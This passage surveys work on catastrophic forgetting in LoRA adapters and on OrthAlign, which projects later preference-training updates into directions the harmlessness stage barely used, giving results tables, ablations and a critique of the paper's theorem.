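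*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found no significant benefit from O-LoRA on a sequence of image classification tasks. Forgetting was 12.9 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for ordinary LoRA (p = 0.73). The paper attributes this to the adapters already being fairly orthogonal. But the average angle between them was only about 60 degrees, and O-LoRA's penalty barely changed it, so the experiment can't show what a substantial increase in orthogonality would have done.

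Making updates sparse may be a better way to get orthogonal adapters than the penalty. *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?* (2024) proposes N-LoRA, which makes each update sparse so that different tasks rarely change the same parameters. Its adapters were more orthogonal than O-LoRA's, even though O-LoRA trains for orthogonality directly. N-LoRA also led to less forgetting.

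### Orthogonal updates on preference data

OrthAlign, from Lin and colleagues, brings the idea to sequential DPO and has the strongest results on preferences among these methods. After the harmlessness stage, it takes the singular value decomposition of that stage's update and looks for directions the update barely used. Later gradients can change the model only within those directions:

$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{new}} = \hat U\hat U^{\top}\,\nabla_W L_{\mathrm{new}}$$

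The columns of $\hat U$ are the permitted output directions.

A direction that hardly matters now can become important if later training strengthens it. To allow for this, OrthAlign raises the singular values of the weakest directions to the average of the strong ones and measures how the model's reward on the old safety prompts changes. It then lets the update use as many of these directions as it can without moving the reward beyond a set tolerance. For this test, a developer needs some old prompts and a way to score the answers, but not the old preference pairs. LifeAlign's projection has no such test of old behaviour.

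The table shows how many points OrthAlign gained or lost against plain DPO after training on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in that order.

| Model | Data for the later stages | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | UltraFeedback | +34.6 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3 | HelpSteer2 | +39.4 | −4.1 | +1.2 |
| Mistral | UltraFeedback | +50.9 | +2.6 | −1.3 |
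| Mistral | HelpSteer2 | +48.9 | −6.1 | −0.7 |

OrthAlign greatly increased harmlessness, with almost no loss of helpfulness on UltraFeedback but a loss of 4 to 6 points on HelpSteer2. In the same test with Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, OrthAlign reached a harmlessness rate of 87.30 percent, compared with 58.42 percent for Lou and colleagues' sequential method and 56.15 percent for rewarded soups.

The paper's theory doesn't explain these results. It assumes that the gradient of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions, then puts an upper limit on the change in that score after later updates. A higher score means a safer model, so the theorem limits how much safety can improve, not how much it can fall. The proof would make more sense for a safety loss, where an upper limit on the change would limit the decline in safety.

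In a more informative experiment, Lin and colleagues fixed the number of directions the helpfulness stage could use and averaged five runs for each setting. The model's final harmlessness rate was 93.80 percent with 12 directions and 81.34 percent with 26. Helpfulness stayed between about 64 and 66 percent from 14 directions upwards, so the extra directions reduced safety without making the model more helpful.

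Restricting the update to fewer directions also makes it smaller, and a smaller update would protect safety whichever directions it used. The smaller size can't easily explain the whole effect, because the restriction also raised helpfulness in the two-stage comparison, from 60.24 to 65.71 percent. A run restricted to the same number of randomly chosen directions would show how much of the protection comes from choosing directions that the safety update barely used.
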